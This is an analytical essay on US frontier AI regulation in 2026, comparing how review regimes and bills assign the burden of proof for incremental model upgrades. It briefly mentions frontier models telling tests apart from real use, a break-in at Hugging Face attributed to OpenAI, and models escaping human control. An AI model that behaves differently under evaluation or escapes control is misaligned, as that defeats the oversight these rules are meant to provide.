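In August the administration followed the order with an unpublished framework for these reviews. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, pointed out in October that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. It was also unclear whether a developer under review could share its model with foreign governments. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described a bill that requires approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

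Critics call the review system licensing because, in practice, the government asks a developer to wait and decides when the wait is over, and a developer that ignores the request risks losing its market. Legally, the system is not licensing, because no law forbids a developer to release a model without review.

### What unpublished criteria do to a burden of proof

If the government doesn't publish its standard of proof, developers can't plan to meet it and the public can't tell whether a cleared model met it. In the earlier example, tests put the probability of a catastrophe between 0.1% and 5%. Reviewers with a limit of 1% would hold the model back, while reviewers with a limit of 10% would clear it. If the government cleared the model without publishing the limit, the public wouldn't know what probability of catastrophe the reviewers were willing to accept.

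The default is also unclear. The June order mentioned 30 days, but no public rule covers what happens if the reviewers are still unsure after that. A drug company, by contrast, knows that it must supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness.

The government could publish the pass mark and the deadline for its hacking and weapons-design tests while keeping the questions secret, as examiners do. There is a decent argument for hiding the questions, because developers could train their models to pass a published test, and the questions might help an attacker.

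The missing rules matter most for small updates. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, an upgrade of the model that the government had taken off the market in June. Whether an upgrade like that, a price cut or a new tool needs its own federal review depends on which models the framework covers, which was one of Conner's open questions. The best-documented decision to hold back a model after the summer came from a developer, OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, reportedly because of its own tests.

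### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards with four commitments and no dates. The phrase "morally binding", from CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, best describes the accord's legal status.

The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's task force on AI, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to do the following by 31 December:

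- form an internal team to monitor the safety of their models;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The accord gives developers a burden of production. They must show evidence to an auditor and a board committee, but they do not have to persuade either before a release. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. An auditor hired on 31 December might well deliver a first opinion on a model that the company has already replaced.

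### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In July they introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, without the sections on workforce, cybersecurity and research. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though one with "a big stick attached". LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

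The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by size and adds duties at each level.

| Developer | Threshold | Duties added at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
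| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; regularly summarise the risks of internal use for the government |
| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

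The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is very close to the rule B > p × L. Like the bans that California and New York considered, this test applies to a model's total risk, so a verifier would have to fail the last model in the earlier series of five upgrades.

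The verifier must also report within seven days if new capabilities or material changes invalidate an earlier favourable finding. Under the EU's Code and the companies' own policies, the developer decides whether a change is material. The bill gives that decision to someone outside the company, which is probably its most useful idea for dealing with risks that grow gradually.

The verifier may not be independent, because the developer chooses it. The bill tries to correct for this by requiring the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's licence if models that the verifier approved turn out to fall short of the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the bill also shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than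 in most civil cases but a lower one than in criminal cases.

The developer must explain what it has done or intends to do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that response is adequate. Even if the verifier finds it inadequate, the developer can release the model as long as it publishes its own report at the same time, and only an emergency order can stop the release.

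### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has two stages, and the government must meet deadlines at both.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days, by 10 April at the latest, and must "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". The provisional order lapses on 15 April, 45 days after it began, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order issued on 10 April lapses on 9 July. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

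If the government fails to act at any one of these dates, the model goes back on sale, which is the reverse of the default in drug approval. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts.

However, the Secretary's burden is lighter than it looks. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, presides over the hearing, so the party with the burden of persuasion also decides whether it has met that burden. A court can review a final order but may set it aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and the order normally stays in force during the case.

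The definitions also help the government. "Catastrophic risk" means a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to deaths or damage above the limits in California's law, through specified dangers such as help with weapons or escape from human control. Only the risk has to be imminent, not the harm. A Secretary with evidence that the probability of such harm is between 0.1% and 5% could argue that a risk that could be as high as 5% is material and exists now. A developer would answer that the evidence is equally consistent with 0.1%. "Adequate evidence" is too vague to settle the argument, so a court would probably defer to any reasonable conclusion by the Secretary.

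The definition excludes some serious harm. The deaths or damage must come from a single incident, so a thousand small frauds or a slow rise in suicides would not count, even if a model contributed to them. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count either.

The bill improves on California's law in one respect. It treats loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would very likely have required a report within 72 hours.

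Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act in early December, without Obernolte as a sponsor, though the two were still talking. Hashim and colleagues report that it keeps the independent verifiers and the government's power to block dangerous models, and has no binding federal safety standards. The clearest difference from the July version is that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which covers most of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

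### MONITOR, SAFE and Anthropic's draft

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Of the bills, it is the strictest on the burden of proof, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations for testing. A developer with inconclusive evidence would have to gather more or keep the model unreleased.

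Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release and before internal deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government would therefore carry much of the burden of production. Who carries the burden of persuasion would depend on wording that officials have yet to write. A rule that evaluators must find no evidence of danger would favour the developer, unlike a rule that they must be satisfied that the risk is below 1%.

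SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop those capabilities. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The idea has some support inside the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

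A limit on growth is an unusual response to gradually increasing risk because it restricts each step regardless of whether that step is dangerous. It slows the accumulation of risk but doesn't cap it. If a company could raise some measure of capability by 10% every six months, its models would still score about 2.6 times as high after five years (1.1¹⁰). The limit would allow time for tests to catch up, but it would also need a measure of capability that people trust, and training compute is no longer one.

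By contrast, Anthropic's proposal would put the burden of proof on the government, which could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

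Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and a court may review the decision later, so the model is off the market during the dispute. The important difference in Anthropic's draft is that a judge decides first. Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a judge involved after what happened to its models in June, but if a court took two months to rule on a dangerous model, people would be exposed to it during that time.

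| Proposal | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's draft | The government must show a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Release |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The developer must publish its own assessment; the Secretary must justify an emergency order | Release, unless the Secretary finds the evidence adequate for an order, which lapses if not renewed |
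| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators test the model, which must meet federal standards | Depends on how officials write the standards |
| MONITOR Act | The developer must obtain approval | No release |

Senate negotiators were working on another bill in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and the burden of proof normally stays with whoever accuses the company of failing to take them.

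None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

### Modified models under the FRONTIER Act

Like California's law, the July text counts compute cumulatively. The total for the 10²⁶ threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer.

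Once a model is over the threshold, a substantial modification requires a new report. The bill defines this as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are publishing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding a new feature. The definition covers some changes that don't alter the weights, perhaps including the bank's decision in the earlier example to let a model install software by itself.

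The definition does not clearly cover further training. If a developer trains a model for another month and offers it through the same website with the same features, the way it is deployed has not changed. The developer would have to report only if the result was a "new" model, a term the bill does not define. However, another clause mentions fine-tuning "or other substantial modification", which suggests that fine-tuning always counts as a substantial modification. A developer could therefore use the text to argue that further training need not be reported, and a regulator could use it to argue the opposite.

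The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria that settle this. The bill neither requires nor prevents criteria that add up small changes. The simplest fix would be to borrow the rule for medical devices and compare each version with the last one the developer fully assessed.

Six months may be optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out a similar problem in a proposal that OpenAI published in June. It noted that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting critical cyber incidents, and that four years later officials still had no settled definition of a critical incident. Until the criteria exist, each developer would apply the process in its own framework.

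The Commerce Department must review the compute threshold at least every two years but may only raise it. This works against the bill's purpose, because better algorithms may make a lower threshold necessary. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, after three years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and no official could bring the new model under the Act.

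Emergency orders are much better at covering modified versions of a model. By default, an order covers any model made by altering the named model's weights, including by compressing it or merging it with another. It also covers models that a company later trains in substantial part on the named model's outputs. A developer could not escape an order by releasing the same model under a new version number. This is stricter than the US treatment of recalled medical devices.

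However, an order binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the weights. It would therefore usually come too late for an open-weight model.

### Prior restraint on speech

A prior restraint is a government order that prevents speech in advance rather than punishing it afterwards, and American courts are unusually hostile to such orders. *Out of Control* raised the objection that drug-style approval of AI would be a prior restraint, because a chatbot is a tool for producing speech.

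The nearest precedent also involves export controls. In the 1990s the US government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules, so the courts never settled the question.

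In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. It held that the censor bears the burden of proving that a film lacks constitutional protection, must promptly approve the film or go to court, and may hold it back only briefly before a judge decides. If courts treated AI models like films, Congress could not put the burden of proof on developers. The MONITOR Act would then be highly vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, while Anthropic's draft would be almost entirely consistent with the case law.

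The best reply is that releasing a model is mostly unlike showing a film. The panel in Bernstein's case stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads billions of weights for that purpose. A rule that holds back a model because it can break into a power company's computers targets what the model does, regardless of what it expresses. This argument seems right for hacking and autonomous agents. It is less convincing for a model that is dangerous because it can explain how to make a pathogen, since an explanation is speech by any ordinary definition. The FRONTIER Act reduces the problem by excluding risks from information that is already public in a similar form.

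FRONTIER's emergency orders would probably survive a court challenge better than a general approval requirement, because the Secretary bears the burden of proof and the orders expire. Their weakness is that no court may review a provisional order before the final one, except to hear a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. A developer who accepted the law but argued that a particular order suppressed speech might have to wait up to 45 days for review.

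The current system is harder to defend than either. Courts have repeatedly struck down permit schemes that let officials decide as they liked, and when no outsider can read the framework, a judge has very little evidence that officials were following rules.

### Political abuse

A government that can hold back a model can also use that power to punish critics or reward allies. In the summer of 2026, the federal government withdrew one company's models and cleared a rival's. Both decisions may have been correct, but without published criteria, outsiders can't check whether the government held both companies to the same standard, and an honest official can't prove that it did.

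In response, the July FRONTIER Act would bar any official, "including the President", from restricting a frontier model as an imminent catastrophic risk except through the Act's own procedure. A developer could sue to stop an attempt to bypass that procedure. The Secretary would have to give written reasons with a final order. The Secretary would also have to apply any assessment methods the department had published, unless the emergency was too urgent for that at the provisional stage. Four congressional committees would get a copy of each order within three days.

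If the bill had been law in June, the government could not simply have used export controls against Mythos and Fable as a response to imminent catastrophic risk. But it could have cited a different reason, such as espionage. The bill partly addresses this by applying whenever catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the reason for an action, but Anthropic would then have had to prove officials' real reasons.

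The Secretary can also abuse this power by not using it. Only the Secretary can issue an emergency order, so if a verifier refers a dangerous model made by a company with friends in the administration, the Secretary may decline to act and leave the model unchecked. Putting the burden on the government protects developers from a hostile administration, but it gives the public little protection when the administration favors a developer. An approval system has the opposite weakness, since officials can hurt a company just by delaying a decision.

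Requiring officials to ask a court for an order, as Anthropic's draft does, is the best safeguard against vindictive orders, but it does not address the risk that an official never asks for one.

### Advantage to incumbents

Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and months of delay, but new competitors often can't. If verification costs $10 million a year, it takes about 0.3% of the AI spending of a company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, but half the budget of a start-up with $20 million a year.

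The sponsors reply that the duties fall on the biggest spenders, not on smaller innovators (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The thresholds support this, since the start-up in the example would not need a verifier and would have no duties under the Act unless it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The thresholds may be too generous to newcomers. A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on a single very advanced model and sold nothing would fail the revenue test. Although it would still have to report incidents and obey an emergency order, it would need no safety framework, annual audit or verifier. This exemption for a developer that keeps its model to itself is odd in a rule about catastrophic risk. Counting a company as large if it passes either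 test would fix the problem.

In September, a top OpenAI executive endorsed a plan for compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company may think the reviews are needed, or it may have noticed that it can pay for them more easily than a rival can, or both. Its motives don't affect whether the reviews would work.

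The objection is stronger against approval. A start-up with six months of money left can survive an audit that runs alongside its business, but may not survive a six-month wait for permission to sell its only product. A law like MONITOR could limit the damage by setting a high capability threshold, or by giving a company's first model priority in review over an established company's tenth.

### A review body too small for the pace of releases

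The Institute for Security and Technology states the capacity objection most clearly in its discussion of OpenAI's proposal. The proposal would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation was not finished by its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

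The centre's capacity was uncertain from the start. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported in June that the centre had no funding without congressional approval.

The default matters a lot when developers submit models faster than an agency can review them. If a review takes 30 days and the agency has enough staff for two at a time, it can complete about 24 a year. Five developers that each release a new model or significant upgrade every six weeks would submit about 43. If models are released automatically when the deadline passes, 19 of the 43 would go out without a completed review. If they have to wait for approval, the agency would end its first year with a backlog that would take more than nine months to clear, and the queue would keep growing.

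Both outcomes also give developers and officials a reason to misclassify upgrades. A developer facing a nine-month queue will want to call its next model a minor update, and an overworked official will want to agree. A shortage of reviewers can therefore let risk increase gradually, even under a law written to prevent that.

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills are meant to avoid the bottleneck by having private organisations do the testing. FRONTIER calls for reports every six months, so the number of reports doesn't grow with the number of releases, and the organisations can grow without waiting for Congress to fund them. Boeing's history shows the risk of delegating this work, since the FAA relied on Boeing employees for certification and lost track of MCAS. An independent firm is better placed than an employee, but it still depends on the developer for fees and information, so the government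 needs enough experts of its own to notice when the firm's work is poor.

Building such an industry also takes time. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers do not need a verifier until a year after the department first licenses one that has room for clients. The duty would therefore begin after about 18 months at the earliest, and it would never begin if no qualified organisation applied. Most of SAFE's measures would also take effect after 18 months, although its emergency orders would be available almost at once.

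Anthropic released or previewed new models in April, June, July, September and November 2026. At that pace, it would release about 11 more before either system was fully running. A legislature can't shorten the wait much without asking unprepared people to judge dangerous models, but it could require developers to keep the test results and earlier versions of everything they release in the meantime. The first verifiers could then compare a new model with one from before the law.

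## One series of releases under each regime

In this invented example, a developer releases a model that scores 40 out of 100 on a test of dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems, and passes a full review. Six updates follow, each scoring 4 points more than the last. The level of concern is 60, and a model within 5 points of an earlier one counts as similar to it. Each update uses 10% as much computing power as the original training run. A separate rule requires a full review once modifications use more than a third of that original computing power.

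| Model | Score | Rise since the previous model | Rise since the last fully reviewed model | Total added compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 40 | | | 0% |
| Update 1 | 44 | 4 | 4 | 10% |
| Update 2 | 48 | 4 | 8 (review) | 20% |
| Update 3 | 52 | 4 | 4 | 30% |
| Update 4 | 56 | 4 | 8 (review) | 40% (review) |
| Update 5 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Update 6 | 64 | 4 | 8 (review) | 60% |

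If the baseline is the previous model, no update triggers a review, because each one adds 4 points and the threshold is 5. The last model scores 24 points higher than the only one anybody reviewed.

If each update is compared with the last fully reviewed model, updates 2, 4 and 6 trigger reviews. Update 5 is the first to reach the level of concern, but it is released without a full review because it scores only 4 points above update 4. An absolute limit of 60 stops update 5 whatever the earlier models scored.

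Under the compute rule, whether a review is required depends on whether the regulator counts updates separately or together. Each update uses 10%, so none reaches a third alone. Together, they reach 30% at update 3 and 40% at update 4, which triggers a review.

The developer also controls the size of each step. A developer with an 8-point improvement could release it in two halves and avoid the review that a single release would trigger, even though the final model would be just as dangerous.

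### What measurement error does to the burden of proof

Real scores include random error. Suppose this error has a standard deviation of 3 points, so that about two-thirds of measurements fall within 3 points of the true value. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or 4.24 points. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a tester can conclude that the new model is more capable only if the measured rise exceeds 1.645 × 4.24 = 6.98 points.

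The true rise at each update is 4 points. The cut-off of 6.98 is (6.98 − 4) / 4.24 = 0.70 standard deviations above that, so the measured rise reaches it only about 24% of the time, and the test misses a typical step about three times out of four. The whole rise of 24 points is four standard deviations above the cut-off, so the test almost always detects it.

Suppose a rule exempts an update from review if the updated model is similar to the previous one, and someone has to prove whether it is.

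- **The developer must show that the rise is under 5 points.** The measured rise has to be below 5 − 6.98 = −1.98, which means the new model must score about 2 points less than the old one. With a true rise of 4, this happens about 8% of the time.
- **The regulator must show that the rise is over 5 points.** The measured rise has to be above 5 + 6.98 = 11.98, which happens about 3% of the time.

In the other 89% of cases, neither side can prove anything, so the burden of proof decides the outcome. If the developer bears the burden, 92% of these updates go to full review, although all of them are similar to their predecessors. If the regulator bears it, 97% avoid review.

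The burden of proof affects the absolute limit similarly. For a single score, the margin is 1.645 × 3 = 4.9 points. A developer that must show a model is below 60 needs a measured score under about 55, while a regulator that must show it is above 60 needs a score over about 65. Moving the burden from the developer to the regulator raises the practical limit by about 10 points, or two and a half updates.

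| Model | True score | Chance of release if the developer must show a score below 60 | Chance of release if the regulator must show a score above 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update 3 | 52 | 85% | Over 99% |
| Update 4 | 56 | 38% | Over 99% |
| Update 5 | 60 | 5% | 95% |
| Update 6 | 64 | Under 1% | 62% |

More testing narrows the gap if the errors are random. To have an 80% chance of showing that a 4-point rise is under 5 points, the developer would need to average about 112 independent tests of each model. Showing only that the rise is above zero would take about seven.

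Running more tests does not help if they all have the same flaw. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as giving it several attempts and keeping the best. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Either problem could make every test underestimate the model.

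An error in the baseline score also carries into later comparisons, as it did in the simulations of biocreep. If the original model's score were wrongly measured as 43 instead of 40, update 2, at 48, would appear only 5 points higher and would pass as similar.

### The series under each regime

The next table applies the main regimes to the series, with ten weeks between releases. The assumption for rules that cover only "material" or "significant" changes is that a rise of up to 5 points is too small to qualify.

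| Regime | Who must prove what | Default | Baseline | First full review after the original | What passes unexamined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug approval, if each update is a new drug | The developer must show that benefits outweigh risks | No release | None; each model stands alone | Update 1 | Uses other than the approved one |
| Drug approval, if each update is a minor change | The developer assesses its own change | Release | The product before that change | None | The combined effect of all six |
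| Medical devices, maker's own upgrades | The developer must show equivalence | No release once a filing is due | Last cleared version | None; comparisons at updates 2, 4 and 6 | Total risk |
| EU law on gene-edited plants | The developer must show equivalence | No exemption | Conventional plants, with a fixed limit on changes | Update 2, then every update | Combinations of exempt products |
| EU Code for AI models | The developer must find the risk acceptable by its own limit | Release | Last fully assessed model, on the stricter reading | Update 2 | Updates 1, 3 and 5 get lighter treatment |
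| Google DeepMind's policy | The developer judges its own evidence | Release | Last fully assessed version | Update 2 at the earliest | Gains that the company considers immaterial |
| OpenAI's policy | The developer judges its own evidence | Release below the threshold | Capability thresholds | About update 5 | Increases well below the threshold |
| Anthropic's policy | The developer judges its own evidence | Release | All models with a published risk analysis | The next regular report | Total risk between reports |
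| State laws | The developer publishes its own assessment | Release | Not defined | None, if no update is "substantial" | Possibly all six |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A verifier judges the developer's case; the government must justify an emergency order | Release | None; benefits against total risk | First six-monthly verification, after update 2 | Releases between verifications |
| MONITOR Act | The developer must obtain approval | No release | Depends on the approval rules | Update 1, if it needs its own approval | Updates that need no new approval |

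Drug approval is either the strictest or the most lenient regime, depending on how the law classifies an update. A strict burden of proof is of little use if the developer can choose the lenient category. Under the device rule, the gradual increase does trigger a review, but the regulator then compares update 6 with update 4 and need not consider whether 64 is too high.

Current federal practice is missing from the table because the government has not published its rules.

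Anthropic's policy has an unusual gap. Between regular risk reports, it requires a new analysis only for a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. Anthropic counts a system card, the safety document it publishes with a release, as an analysis. If every update has a system card, the baseline rises each time, and each new model is in effect compared with the best previous one.

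The regular reports only partly fill the gap. A report can leave out models released in the 30 days before its publication, and the next report can come six months later. A model could therefore be on sale for about seven months before a risk report covered it. If updates came out every ten weeks, two or three more would be out by then.

### Tools, price and use

The series so far assumes that a test of the bare model measures its danger. Suppose that at update 4 the developer also gives the model a tool for running the code it writes. The model would score 62 if tested with this tool, but the bare model still scores 56. A rule based on the bare score would not take effect until update 5, ten weeks after the product passed the level of concern.

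Testing with tools helps only if somebody repeats the test when the tools change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer's policy that tries to allow for the tools an attacker might use but does not specify how much extra compute or time should trigger another test.

A lower price can increase the risk by increasing use, even if no score changes. In the earlier example, each use of a model had a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and ten million uses gave a total probability of about 1%. If the developer cut the price six times and use doubled each time, there would be 640 million uses over the same period. The probability would be 1 − e^(−0.64), or about 47%, even if the model's score had stayed at 40.

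A rule could require a new review whenever use had grown tenfold since the last one. Here it would require one after the fourth price cut, when use had grown 16-fold and the probability was about 15%. A lower threshold would prompt a review sooner but would penalise a developer just for being popular. Most extra use is harmless, and only the developer has accurate figures for it.

### How realistic the steps are

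The best public data on gradual improvement come from the research group Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Anthropic's Opus models form a series of exactly six updates.

| Model | Release date | Index score (90% interval) | Rise | Days since the previous model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 143.0 (140.9–144.5) | | |
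| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 144.4 (142.3–146.2) | 1.4 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | 5.5 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 5.0 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 (154.1–157.7) | 1.0 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 (155.6–159.8) | 1.8 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 (158.9–164.7) | 3.9 | 57 |

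The average rise was 3.1 points and the average gap was 71 days, both close to the averages in the invented series. In four of the six updates, the new model's interval overlaps with the old one's, so the index does not clearly separate the two models. But it easily separates the first model from the last, because the bottom of Opus 5's interval is 14 points above the top of Opus 4's.

OpenAI's series was even smoother. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, leaving out specialised versions, five updates changed the score by −0.4, 3.7, 3.2, 2.2 and 2.4 points. With a 5-point band, none would have counted as different from its predecessor, although the score rose 11 points in total.

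The industry-wide record has also risen in small steps. Between o1-mini in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, twelve models set a new record on the index, by an average of 2.2 points. Only OpenAI's o1 raised the record by more than 5 points. According to The Decoder, the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for roughly a year.

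These data only partly support the example. A 5-point band on Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary, and equals about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Opus 4.6 would have exceeded the band by a hundredth of a point. The index is also more precise than the invented test. Its intervals for the Opus models imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which would let a tester detect an average step about half the time, instead of 24% of the time.

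More importantly, the index measures general capability, and a dangerous skill may grow at a different rate. A model that can do nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack may fail every test of the full attack, and its successor may pass most of them. A jump as large as Claude Mythos Preview's would stand out under nearly any rule, so the choice of baseline matters for the more ordinary releases in between.

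The clear limit of 60 is less realistic than the small steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic's safeguard standards included no numerical thresholds. If the only limit is that a model must not provide "significant help" to an attacker, nobody can say exactly which update crossed it.

### Comparing models with those of rivals

Developers often justify a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. Using a world without the technology as the baseline is uncontroversial, but using rivals' models is disputed. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that the safety policies of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly.

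The argument for it is that if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, blocking the request on your own model inconveniences honest users and prevents very little harm. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all six companies, adds that a fixed standard could "handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards". But it warns that comparing models with a moving baseline may lead to "risk creep", and treats the choice between the two as unresolved.

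Suppose two developers share the invented series. One releases the models that score 40, 48, 56 and 64, and the other releases those that score 44, 52 and 60. Each new model scores 4 points above the rival's best, so each developer can say that it has added very little. But each developer's own models improve by 8 points at a time, which would trigger a review even under the weak rule that compares a model with its predecessor. The rival's best model is therefore the most lenient baseline in this case.

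Williams and colleagues report that under Meta's 2025 policy, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If two companies each had a model that could enable the same attack, neither model would meet this definition, because the attack could still happen with the other one.

The argument also holds only if attackers know that the rival's model is dangerous, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three. An attacker may use the best-known chatbot, and one model may be good at planning an attack while another is good at writing the code.

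For accidents, the argument is weaker still. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second company that lowers its safeguards exposes its own users too. And if each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so the second model nearly doubles the risk. This objection seems decisive to me for loss of control, even if marginal risk remains a fair consideration for some kinds of misuse.

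European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but more strictly. Ziosi and colleagues cite its GAMAB principle (the initials are French), under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. If AI regulators applied this principle to the series, no update would pass unless new safeguards offset its extra 4 points, whereas the companies' clauses allow a small increase each time.

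A baseline set by rivals' models is especially risky for open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends lighter measures for models well below the closed-weight frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. If the gap on the invented test were also 8 points, and that counted as "well below", an open model would reach 60 when the frontier was at 68 and get the lighter measures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer can withdraw a closed model quickly but cannot effectively withdraw published weights. It therefore rejects making an open release depend on a comparison with the developer's previous one.

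Anthropic's current policy requires more explanation when the company relies on marginal risk. If Anthropic judges that the industry's total risk is high and uses rivals' models to help justify going ahead, its risk report must compare its safeguards with theirs, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Readers can criticise the argument, but the policy does not cap the total risk.

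### Remedies and their costs

Several simple rules would catch at least part of the gradual increase. The table does not account for measurement error. It also counts a review as needless if the model is still below 60, although such a review might find some other danger.

| Rule | Updates that get a full review | Needless reviews | Updates at 60 or above that escape review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
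| Compare with the previous model | None | 0 | 5 and 6 |
| Compare with the last reviewed model | 2, 4 and 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Compare with the original model | 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 3 | None |
| Add up compute, restarting after each review | 4 | 1 | 5 and 6 |
| Make each review expire after six months | 2 and 5 | 1 | 6, for 18 weeks |
| Set a limit of 60 in advance | 5 and 6 | 0 | None |
| Combine the limit with the last reviewed model | 2, 4, 5 and 6 | 2 | None |

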